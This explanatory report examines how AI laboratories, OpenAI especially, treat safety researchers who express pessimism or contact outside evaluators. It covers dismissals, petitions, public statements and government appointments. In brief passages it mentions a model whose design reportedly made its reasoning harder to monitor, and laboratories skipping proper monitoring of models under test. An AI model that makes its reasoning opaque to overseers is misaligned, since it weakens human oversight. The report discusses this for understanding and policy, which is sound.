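Whistleblower law protects disclosure, so it does little for pessimists who disclose nothing. They depend mainly on their employer's tolerance and on how easily they could find another job.

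### What a public listing could change

A company preparing to sell shares to the public has new reasons to control what its staff say. American securities rules restrict its public statements around the sale, and lawyers often advise employees to avoid publicity in case a remark seems to come from the company. Anthropic was preparing for such a sale in September 2026, but Evan Hubinger still wrote that month that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

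A stock market listing could also help some critics. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer is misleading investors. If a prospectus assured investors that a laboratory had a reliable method for controlling its future models, and a researcher there knew that it didn't, the law would cover her complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission as a report of possible fraud. She would need to identify a false statement in the prospectus, not just report a high p(doom).

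## Researchers who were dismissed, and the dispute over why

American law gives little protection to a researcher who sends unpublished results to an outside evaluator, even if the results reveal a danger. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over roughly this kind of contact. The three deny giving outsiders anything confidential. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising safety concerns.

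### The leak inquiry

All three worked on the safety of OpenAI's models. Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing from the text it writes while reasoning. Korbak was also METR's technical contact when OpenAI brought in the testing non-profit to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep future models monitorable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

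On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report. That month OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. OpenAI found that their chats with him had disappearing messages turned on, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

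Many people who value privacy use that setting, and someone leaking secrets probably would too, so its use doesn't show what the messages contained. Because it deletes messages from both phones, chats that could have cleared the researchers may no longer exist.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which accused three unnamed people of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The Journal then named them, citing anonymous sources. The researchers say they did not take the story to the press themselves.

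### What the researchers wrote

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the Astra article and argued that they had no reason to leak the information, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. This argument is somewhat persuasive, although someone who feared such designs might also have wanted the public to know about this one.

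They also wrote that they had kept to "the working norms of the time". OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni checked in with his managers, understood that senior people supported his work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Both sides could be right, because a norm is what colleagues do and managers tolerate, while a policy is a written rule. If OpenAI had a strict policy that it rarely enforced, the researchers could have followed the norms and broken the policy. This is consistent with their main complaint in the letter, which was that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess where the limit is. They did not accuse OpenAI in the letter of punishing them for their opinions.

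They went further in their own posts on X, where each explained the firings differently. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

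Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She said her inbox showed the executive's messages alongside her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's first statement mentioned "accessing" information a week before Wang published her account, so the company probably didn't invent that reason in response to her. Her account should be easy to check, because her request to IT, the record of what she opened and her message to the executive should all have timestamps. If those records support her, firing her for the email alone would be very harsh.

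### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI defended the firings on 9 October. It said it had acted after a thorough investigation and called the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI also gave TechCrunch an internal memo by a research leader. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the memo's central denial, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and accepted their recommendations, which were to place outside auditors inside the company, keep frontier models monitorable, and keep safety staff talking openly with outside experts.

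An OpenAI spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. But the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken and how it protects employees who raise concerns. It told Fortune much the same, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. These statements are hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard, unless OpenAI objected to the channel he used or to particular things he told METR, rather than to the contact itself.

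OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little. It can't describe a leaked secret without revealing more of it, and publishing details of an employee's misconduct risks a lawsuit. But it could have named the policies without revealing any secret.

### What happened afterwards

Critics reacted within hours of the first report. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who said Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Neither side had given a detailed account by then, so the quote is evidence of some campaigners' distrust of OpenAI but reveals little about the dismissals.

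On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire staff who shared safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November but, as members of the House minority, could not compel an answer. OpenAI did not appear to have published a reply by early December.

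Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or reduce auditors' access. On 12 September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If he keeps that promise, OpenAI probably fired people for private chats because it was worried about leaks. If the company cuts off auditors too, it is more likely to be avoiding scrutiny.

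The researchers' claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is plausible but second-hand. AIWI's new survey covers OpenAI staff and could provide some evidence if it records when people replied, since answers from before and after 1 October could then be compared.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In an earlier case, The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as a former member of the Superalignment team and an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Nobody said publicly at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

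Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. After a security incident he sent the memo to some board members, which displeased the company's leaders, and human resources gave him a formal warning. Before firing him, OpenAI had a lawyer question him about his views on AI and about whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

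The alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers and considered harmless. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timetable he thought was already public. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

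If that is true, his dismissal was partly retaliation even if he did break the rule, because an employer retaliates when it fires someone for a breach that it would only have warned a quieter employee about. OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The dispute over the planning date also shows that a forecast can also be a disclosure. "AI may match people by 2028" is an ordinary opinion in an essay, but in a company document it may reveal what the company is preparing for, which competitors would like to know. A researcher who discusses her forecasts outside the company may find it hard to tell which of them her employer regards as company plans.

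Neither man's career seems to have suffered for long. Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, and then founded an investment firm of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Izmailov, who does not seem to have given a detailed public account, later worked at Anthropic, another frontier laboratory, despite his dismissal for leaking. Both were talented people in a field short of talent, and an engineer with a weaker record might have found the accusation much harder to overcome.

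### Testing for retaliation

Five questions help to tell retaliation from the enforcement of a rule.

| Question | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| What had they said? | All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development | He had criticised OpenAI's security to the board |
| How soon did OpenAI act? | Within weeks | By his account, it warned him within days and fired him months later |
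| Did it treat others who shared information alike? | Unknown | Unknown, though he says such sharing was normal |
| Was the rule clear? | OpenAI says it was; they say some policies were still being developed | He says he had no reason to think the disputed line was confidential |
| Who reviewed the decision? | No known outside reviewer | No known outside reviewer |

The timing in the 2026 case does little to show why OpenAI acted. The researchers' posts and the suspected leak both dated from September, and OpenAI responded within weeks of both. Aschenbrenner's case offers better evidence, because he reports an explicit statement of motive. But he is the only public source for it, and he has an obvious interest in the outcome.

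The answer to the third question would help most in judging OpenAI's explanation. If OpenAI searched only its critics' phones, or if executives sent similar material to outsiders and kept their jobs, the explanation would look much weaker. If it had also fired people with no record of criticism for the same conduct, the explanation would look strong. Only OpenAI knows how it has handled other suspected leaks.

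Still, there is some evidence that calling for caution was not enough to get someone fired. By the researchers' own count, 394 of Wang's former colleagues had signed the July 2026 petition to pace AI development. OpenAI can't have been dismissing people simply for wanting to slow down, or it would have dismissed hundreds. But it might have singled out a few of the most active, especially if they also had close ties to outside evaluators.

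According to the House Democrats' letter, two other employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Later events proved the employees' criticism of their own laboratory accurate. If the two still work at OpenAI and have kept their duties, that would support the company's claim that it tolerates dissent. Constantin doesn't report what became of them.

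OpenAI could settle much of the fourth question by publishing the policies with their effective dates. If a rule against unapproved contact with outside researchers existed in June, that would support OpenAI, but if OpenAI wrote the rule in September and applied it to conduct in August, that would support the researchers. The answer may also differ among the three researchers. Whether Wang was entitled to read an inbox is separate from the rules for talking to METR, so a sound case against one of them would not make the other two dismissals fair.

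An independent reviewer could examine all of this in private, which would address OpenAI's concern about revealing secrets. The three bodies that received the letter are part of OpenAI's oversight structure, so they could ask for the investigation file. Their findings would be less credible than an outsider's, but more credible than a memo from management.

### Removals that did not involve a leak

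In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member and a researcher at Georgetown University, co-wrote an academic paper on how companies and governments signal their intentions. The paper contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had pushed rivals to hurry, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. According to The New York Times, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner later said that Altman tried to push her off the board.

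She did lose her seat in November 2023, but only after she and three other directors had dismissed Altman. He returned within days, on terms that included her departure. It's impossible to say how much the paper contributed, because any chief executive would want to be rid of directors who had just fired him. The reprimand is easier to interpret. Toner was relying on public information and the complaint was about harm to the company, so it looks like a loyalty penalty, though a mild one. Altman had a reasonable argument too, since a director's criticism carries more weight than an employee's and she owed duties to the organisation. (OpenAI's board was then responsible for a non-profit mission, however, so it is debatable whether those duties required her to protect the company's reputation.)

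Another dismissal became public in February 2026. KFGO, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired a top safety executive after she opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The case did not involve outsiders or documents, and her objection concerned a product rather than the risk of catastrophe, but it raises the same difficulty as the others. The only public evidence linking her objection to her firing is the order of events, and the allegation against her may be true.

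### No known dismissal for a probability estimate

Neither the employer nor the person who lost the job gave a p(doom) as the reason in any of these cases. Aschenbrenner had criticised OpenAI's security, Toner had compared the company unfavourably with a rival, and the three researchers had pressed for outside scrutiny and monitorable models. These are complaints about the company or proposals for what it should do. OpenAI could have disliked all of them without caring whether the speaker put the chance of extinction at 2 percent or 50 percent.

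This is limited reassurance, because these are only the cases that reached the press. An employer that dismissed a researcher for her forecast would also have reason to cite something else, such as poor performance, in the dismissal letter. A forecast may also lead to a dismissal indirectly. Managers who already regard a researcher as an alarmist may suspect her first when something leaks. Her dismissal would then be a penalty for her forecast, even if the formal reason was a breach of confidentiality.

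At most, these cases suggest that a researcher who makes a pessimistic forecast is more likely to be dismissed if she also criticises her employer or shares material with people outside it. They are not evidence that laboratories fire people for pessimism.

### How secrecy rules deter critics even when applied fairly

A laboratory that enforces its confidentiality policy strictly, regardless of employees' opinions, could still dismiss its critics at a higher rate than other employees. Safety researchers who distrust the company's plans have more reason to consult outside experts, and those conversations give them more chances to disclose confidential information.

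In a hypothetical laboratory of 100 researchers, 30 criticise its safety plans. Twenty researchers, including 15 of the critics, speak with outside experts every week. In a typical year, 10 percent of those with weekly outside contact break the confidentiality policy, compared with 1 percent of the rest, and the laboratory catches and dismisses everyone who does.

| | Frequent outside contact | Little outside contact | Expected dismissals a year | Dismissal rate |
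|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 critics | 15 | 15 | 1.65 | 5.5% |
| 70 other researchers | 5 | 65 | 1.15 | 1.6% |

In this example, critics lose their jobs more than three times as often as uncritical colleagues, although nobody has retaliated against them. Anyone looking for retaliation would have to compare critics with those colleagues who had just as much outside contact. In that comparison, both groups have a dismissal rate of 10 percent.

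The critics' colleagues can't make that comparison, though. They see that people who criticised the company and talked to METR have gone, and that the company won't explain exactly why. Wang stated the lesson publicly: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts that staff will come to believe this whether or not it is true, and will keep quiet about more than the policy forbids.

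An unclear limit makes this worse. Suppose a researcher wants to ask an outside expert whether a strange test result is dangerous. She thinks the question is permitted, but sees a 5 percent chance that her employer will disagree and fire her. If she earns $800,000 a year and would need a year to find an equivalent job, asking has an expected cost of $40,000. Since the benefit of asking goes mostly to other people, she might well say nothing, and the laboratory would lose useful advice that it never meant to stop her from seeking.

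Phone checks can also discourage conversations that involve no secrets. A researcher who shares nothing confidential may still want to text a friend that her managers are reckless, and she has a reason not to if she thinks security staff might one day read the message. OpenAI may have thought it had no other way to trace a leak of valuable designs, and most companies would investigate one. But even an honest search for a leaker gives an employer access to a lot of private criticism, and staff have to trust the employer not to hold that criticism against them.

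Clearer rules about outside contact would make staff less afraid to ask for advice. A laboratory could name the outside evaluators with whom staff may speak, list the kinds of information they may share, and appoint someone to decide unclear cases within a day or two. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. A researcher who followed such rules would have written proof that she had permission. But managers would decide what to permit, and they could refuse when a result was embarrassing. Letting researchers appeal to someone outside the management chain would reduce that risk, provided the laboratory could not dismiss them for appealing.

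## Researchers who spoke publicly and kept their posts

Three weeks before news of OpenAI's dismissals broke, two team leaders at Anthropic wrote publicly that AI might kill everyone and that nobody yet had a reliable way to prevent it. Both seem to have kept their jobs. Such cases are as important as evidence as the dismissals are, because if some outspoken researchers lose their posts and others don't, speaking out can't fully explain the dismissals.

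### Anthropic staff in September 2026

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

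Marks was less harsh about his employer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Marks wrote in a personal capacity and about AI developers in general. Marks said they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thinks researchers can improve how models behave but can't yet reliably align them. His remark that senior staff are the most concerned also gave him some protection, since it implied that his bosses agreed with him.

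Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had less to lose because he had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR. Press reports counted him among Anthropic's researchers. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger, his former manager, meant what he said about the 10 percent, and that "these are not fringe views inside these companies."

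Anthropic doesn't appear to have rebuked any of them in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo points out that they agreed about the danger, not the remedy. Coxon had written that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei had just published an essay saying that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Staff could therefore describe the danger without contradicting Amodei, but not call for a ban.

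Neither Hubinger nor Marks seems to have lost his post by early December. A dismissal would almost certainly have been reported, as OpenAI's was, but a lost project or a missed promotion might not have been.

### What executives say about the risk

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is unusually explicit for the head of a frontier laboratory. In 2023 he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, which TIME printed in full. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war without giving a probability. After Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", but he didn't give a number either.

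An employee of any of these companies can therefore call extinction a serious risk without contradicting the person in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo gave his 70 percent estimate after leaving OpenAI. We know much less about how a lab would treat a current researcher who publicly gave a number that high.

### Signing with a thousand colleagues

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

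A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The list kept growing, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later. The dismissed OpenAI researchers later counted 394 signatures from their company, which is consistent with that growth.

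The table uses slightly later figures from the same day, which Andrew Trask compiled and the newsletter thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed | Some senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Chief executive and several co-founders |
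| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Chief scientist, chief research officer, head of safety |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment |

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company who signed it were publicly agreeing with their employer, so the petition is weak evidence that these companies tolerate dissent.

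Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, including dozens at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or calls from reporters.

A person who signs with hundreds of colleagues is safer than one who speaks alone, even without the employer's approval. Suppose a company would push out at most three critics a year, because losing more would damage morale and recruitment. A lone critic could easily be one of the three, but the average risk for 394 signers would be under 1 percent. Managers also can't infer much about a signer from the wording, since most signers didn't write it. A long list of names can also draw in hesitant colleagues, who in Granovetter's threshold model join once they see that enough others have. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed, hoped for something similar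 between laboratories and countries. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that the others also want to slow down.

The average hides differences between signers, though, and signing does little to protect someone who stands out in other ways. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all signed, and OpenAI dismissed them that autumn for reasons it says were unrelated.

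Joint statements are also safer because they tend to be less explicit. Nate Soares of MIRI, a non-profit known for its pessimism, complained that the petition was "softpedaling". Its first sentence is about how AI could help create a much better future. Soares compared this to engineers praising a bridge's effect on commuting when they disagree about whether its chance of collapse is 2 to 20 percent or 90 percent. The newsletter's author thought Soares was too harsh, but agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

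Seventy signers added their own comments, and a few took more of a risk. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's pursuit of AI smarter than humans "insane and suicidal" when nobody knows how to keep it under control. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. We would learn more about penalties by following the careers of these 70 people than those of the other signers, because these 70 chose their own words.

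Another staff letter put pressure on employers instead of agreeing with them. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of employees at the two companies urged their own leaders to refuse Pentagon demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. If these signers fared as well as the July signers, that would suggest that signing in large numbers protects employees even when management hasn't approved the message.

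### Joshua Achiam's new title

In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to non-profits and said he might be risking his career by speaking out. His team promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

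The reorganisation could have been a punishment for disloyalty. He lost his team within about four months of criticising OpenAI, and his grand title may have disguised a loss of influence. OpenAI would have had good reason to prefer a quiet reorganisation to dismissing him, since he had already said publicly that he might suffer for speaking out.

Achiam's move could also have been routine. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes OpenAI as repeatedly rearranging its safety staff. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, and later merged its safety and research teams under one leader. The rest of Achiam's team had to move too, though they had not written his post. He may also have wanted the new job.

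However, the earlier reorganisations are an imperfect comparison, because OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams when their leaders left, whereas Achiam was still at the company. It would help to know whether OpenAI planned the change before October, and whether a chief futurist has staff, a budget and a say in decisions. Without that information, the timing justifies little more than suspicion.

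Achiam was still at OpenAI in July, when he signed the petition. In his comment he said he hoped any new government powers would not be "expansive or excessive". This might reflect new caution or a common opinion, and the comment does not make clear which.

### Whether insiders should say more

Some people who stay at AI labs admit that they choose their words carefully. Bagiński and Buteau argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) that many safety-minded employees privately consider the race to build advanced AI unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They wanted these employees to say so publicly.

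Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in the discussion that followed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and did not believe alignment was so hard that every current plan was doomed. He also expected a public call for a ban to either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence at the company. He asked readers to remember that people who decline to make such statements may simply disagree with them.

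Nanda wrote that listeners should assume that anyone addressing a large audience, especially on behalf of a big company, "will not be fully speaking their mind". He said a large company lets employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if it trusts them to avoid damaging headlines, and its communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast. An employee who causes trouble probably loses that permission. Nanda could imagine a company firing someone only for repeatedly going on prominent podcasts against instructions, and he wasn't sure even about that.

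Losing permission to speak would be a real but mild penalty, and outsiders would probably notice only that a researcher had stopped giving interviews. Nanda also worried that managers might come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers". If he is right, colleagues who said nothing would suffer too, which gives even researchers who aren't afraid for themselves a reason to hold back.

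Soares replied that this reticence misleads the public. He argued that policymakers look to the labs' scientists to judge whether the danger is real, and that cheerful interviews about technical progress suggest it is under control. He thought researchers should consider leaving if their employer forbade even a passing remark that the race was reckless. Nanda answered that interviews were a small part of his work and that he could do more good from inside a lab.

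Their disagreement depends partly on how much a few more people speaking out would achieve. Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 laboratory employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own company, to shut down. Soares thought that a dozen respected people at one laboratory could change what their colleagues felt able to say. More than a thousand people, including Nanda, signed the July petition, but it asked for much less than a shutdown, so it is consistent with his prediction. It does show that support for preparing to slow down had spread beyond a few outspoken people.

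A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, though in hindsight there often seemed to be no specific consequence worth fearing. Even when this person hardly cared whether they left OpenAI, they were afraid of making someone angry enough to fire them. This is self-censorship, even if OpenAI would not have punished them for speaking. An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable said that calling for a global moratorium inside the company carried little social penalty, but did not expect the same at other laboratories.

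Joe Carlsmith published an estimate of over 10 percent for an existential catastrophe years before Anthropic hired him. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) disclosed that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. The staff may not have asked for changes, but a writer who knows that his new employer will read a draft may soften it anyway.

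### Why some could speak more safely than others

Anthropic staff signed the petition at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times that of Google's. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so more of its staff would sign even if the risk to their careers were the same everywhere. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is a safer place to speak. The share of each company's signers who withheld their names would be a better measure of fear, although it would also partly reflect how much each group dislikes publicity.

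Still, shared beliefs probably protect Anthropic's pessimists. Managers are unlikely to doubt a researcher's judgement for an opinion that the chief executive has also expressed. Anthropic has also hired at least one prominent critic of a competitor, Jan Leike. The petition also lists a William Saunders at Anthropic. If he is the man who compared OpenAI to the Titanic, he is another researcher who resigned in protest and found work at a frontier laboratory.

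Seniority and scarce skills also help researchers keep their jobs after speaking publicly. Hubinger leads research that few people could take over, and dismissing him just before a stock market listing would have caused far more trouble than what he posted. Nanda thought any lab would be unwise to fire someone for speaking because it might create a martyr. A new recruit with few followers and a visa tied to her job can't count on the same protection.

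What a person says may matter as much as where they work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had by his own account been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about the danger when he joined the 2025 discussion. He wrote there that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everyone seemed "really bad". A colleague at OpenAI disagreed with calls for a ban but publicly supported Gao's freedom to speak. Gao still worked there in July 2026, when he signed the petition and described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Achiam, who lost his team in a reorganisation, had objected to something OpenAI had done, whereas Gao was warning about the whole industry. We would expect this if laboratories care more about loyalty than about pessimism, but the comparison rests on two people, and the reorganisation may have had nothing to do with Achiam's criticism.

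Hubinger's case fits this pattern less well, because he faulted his own company and apparently kept his position. He was already outspoken by the time of the 2025 discussion, in which Soares cited him as proof that someone at Anthropic could call the situation reckless and keep working there. About a year later he was leading its alignment science. But he criticised Anthropic for failing to solve a problem that no other laboratory has solved either, and he credited it with trying its best. A current team leader who publicly condemned a particular decision, such as releasing a model she thought unsafe, would test Anthropic's tolerance more.

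## How peers, funders, officials and opponents treat pessimists

Even if a researcher keeps her job, her forecasts can lead people outside her workplace to take her less seriously, including officials who might appoint her, donors who might fund her and specialists who read her work. In government, the best-known case is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had publicly given a high estimate of the danger from AI.

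### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign because Christiano was about to get a post at its new AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that the institute's objectivity could be compromised by his ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe. One source also complained that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing.

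VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources and didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people were threatening to leave. Nobody seems to have publicly resigned over the appointment.

Christiano's risk estimate was not the subject of either complaint, but it became prominent when other outlets retold the story. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described him as a leading doomer who predicted a 50/50 chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he had spoken more vaguely of "doom" on the podcast where he gave that figure. His written estimate of the chance that most humans would die was 20 percent, less than half the figure The Daily Beast reported.

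Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks the president had set, which included work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But Kaushik also understood why scientists used to careful measurement were uneasy about testing for "hypothetical risks". He hoped that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, would reconsider if NIST's best people were going to quit.

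Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she called him and four other appointees "the best in their fields". NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes his task as designing and running tests of frontier models. He had already launched the project that became METR, and he was better qualified to design tests than to judge weapons. Other scientists can repeat a test whatever the tester's p(doom), so bias would have been easier to catch in this job than in most.

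The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and shifted its focus from safety to innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Christiano stayed, and by 2026 he was a senior technical adviser. That may have been a smaller job than head of AI safety, but his forecasts evidently did not stop the new administration from employing him.

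In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Straight Arrow News reported that it pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead reported that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Neither account mentions his views on catastrophe. This evidence suggests that officials cared more about where a researcher had worked than about how much risk he saw, though a director attracts more scrutiny than an adviser.

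On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's non-profit foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on that board. He also joined the foundation's safety committee, which has the final say over new model releases. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), Christiano has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path to reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

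OpenAI thus gave a pessimist who criticises it a say in its most important decisions. It may also have wanted a respected critic for appearances, and Hirschman's account of the official dissenter suggests that colleagues could learn to discount him. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) noted complaints that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. The government also lost Christiano's help with evaluating models, the job Raimondo had hired him to do. He remains an adviser at CAISI but must stay out of all model evaluations there.

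Other pessimists can't infer much about their own prospects from Paul Christiano's career. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT, and few researchers have a comparable achievement to offset an unpopular forecast.

### Arguments about "doomers"

People who think AI risk is exaggerated often call those who warn of it "doomers." The word covers a researcher with a p(doom) of 10 percent as well as one at 99 percent, although the two may want very different policies. Reporters use similar words. The Information ran the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, although Coxon gave no probability of his own in his first post.

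Three prominent critics, Yann LeCun and the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, have answered pessimists' arguments and also attacked their motives. Andreessen made his case in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Sacks advised the White House on AI from 2025 and had stepped back from daily involvement by June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

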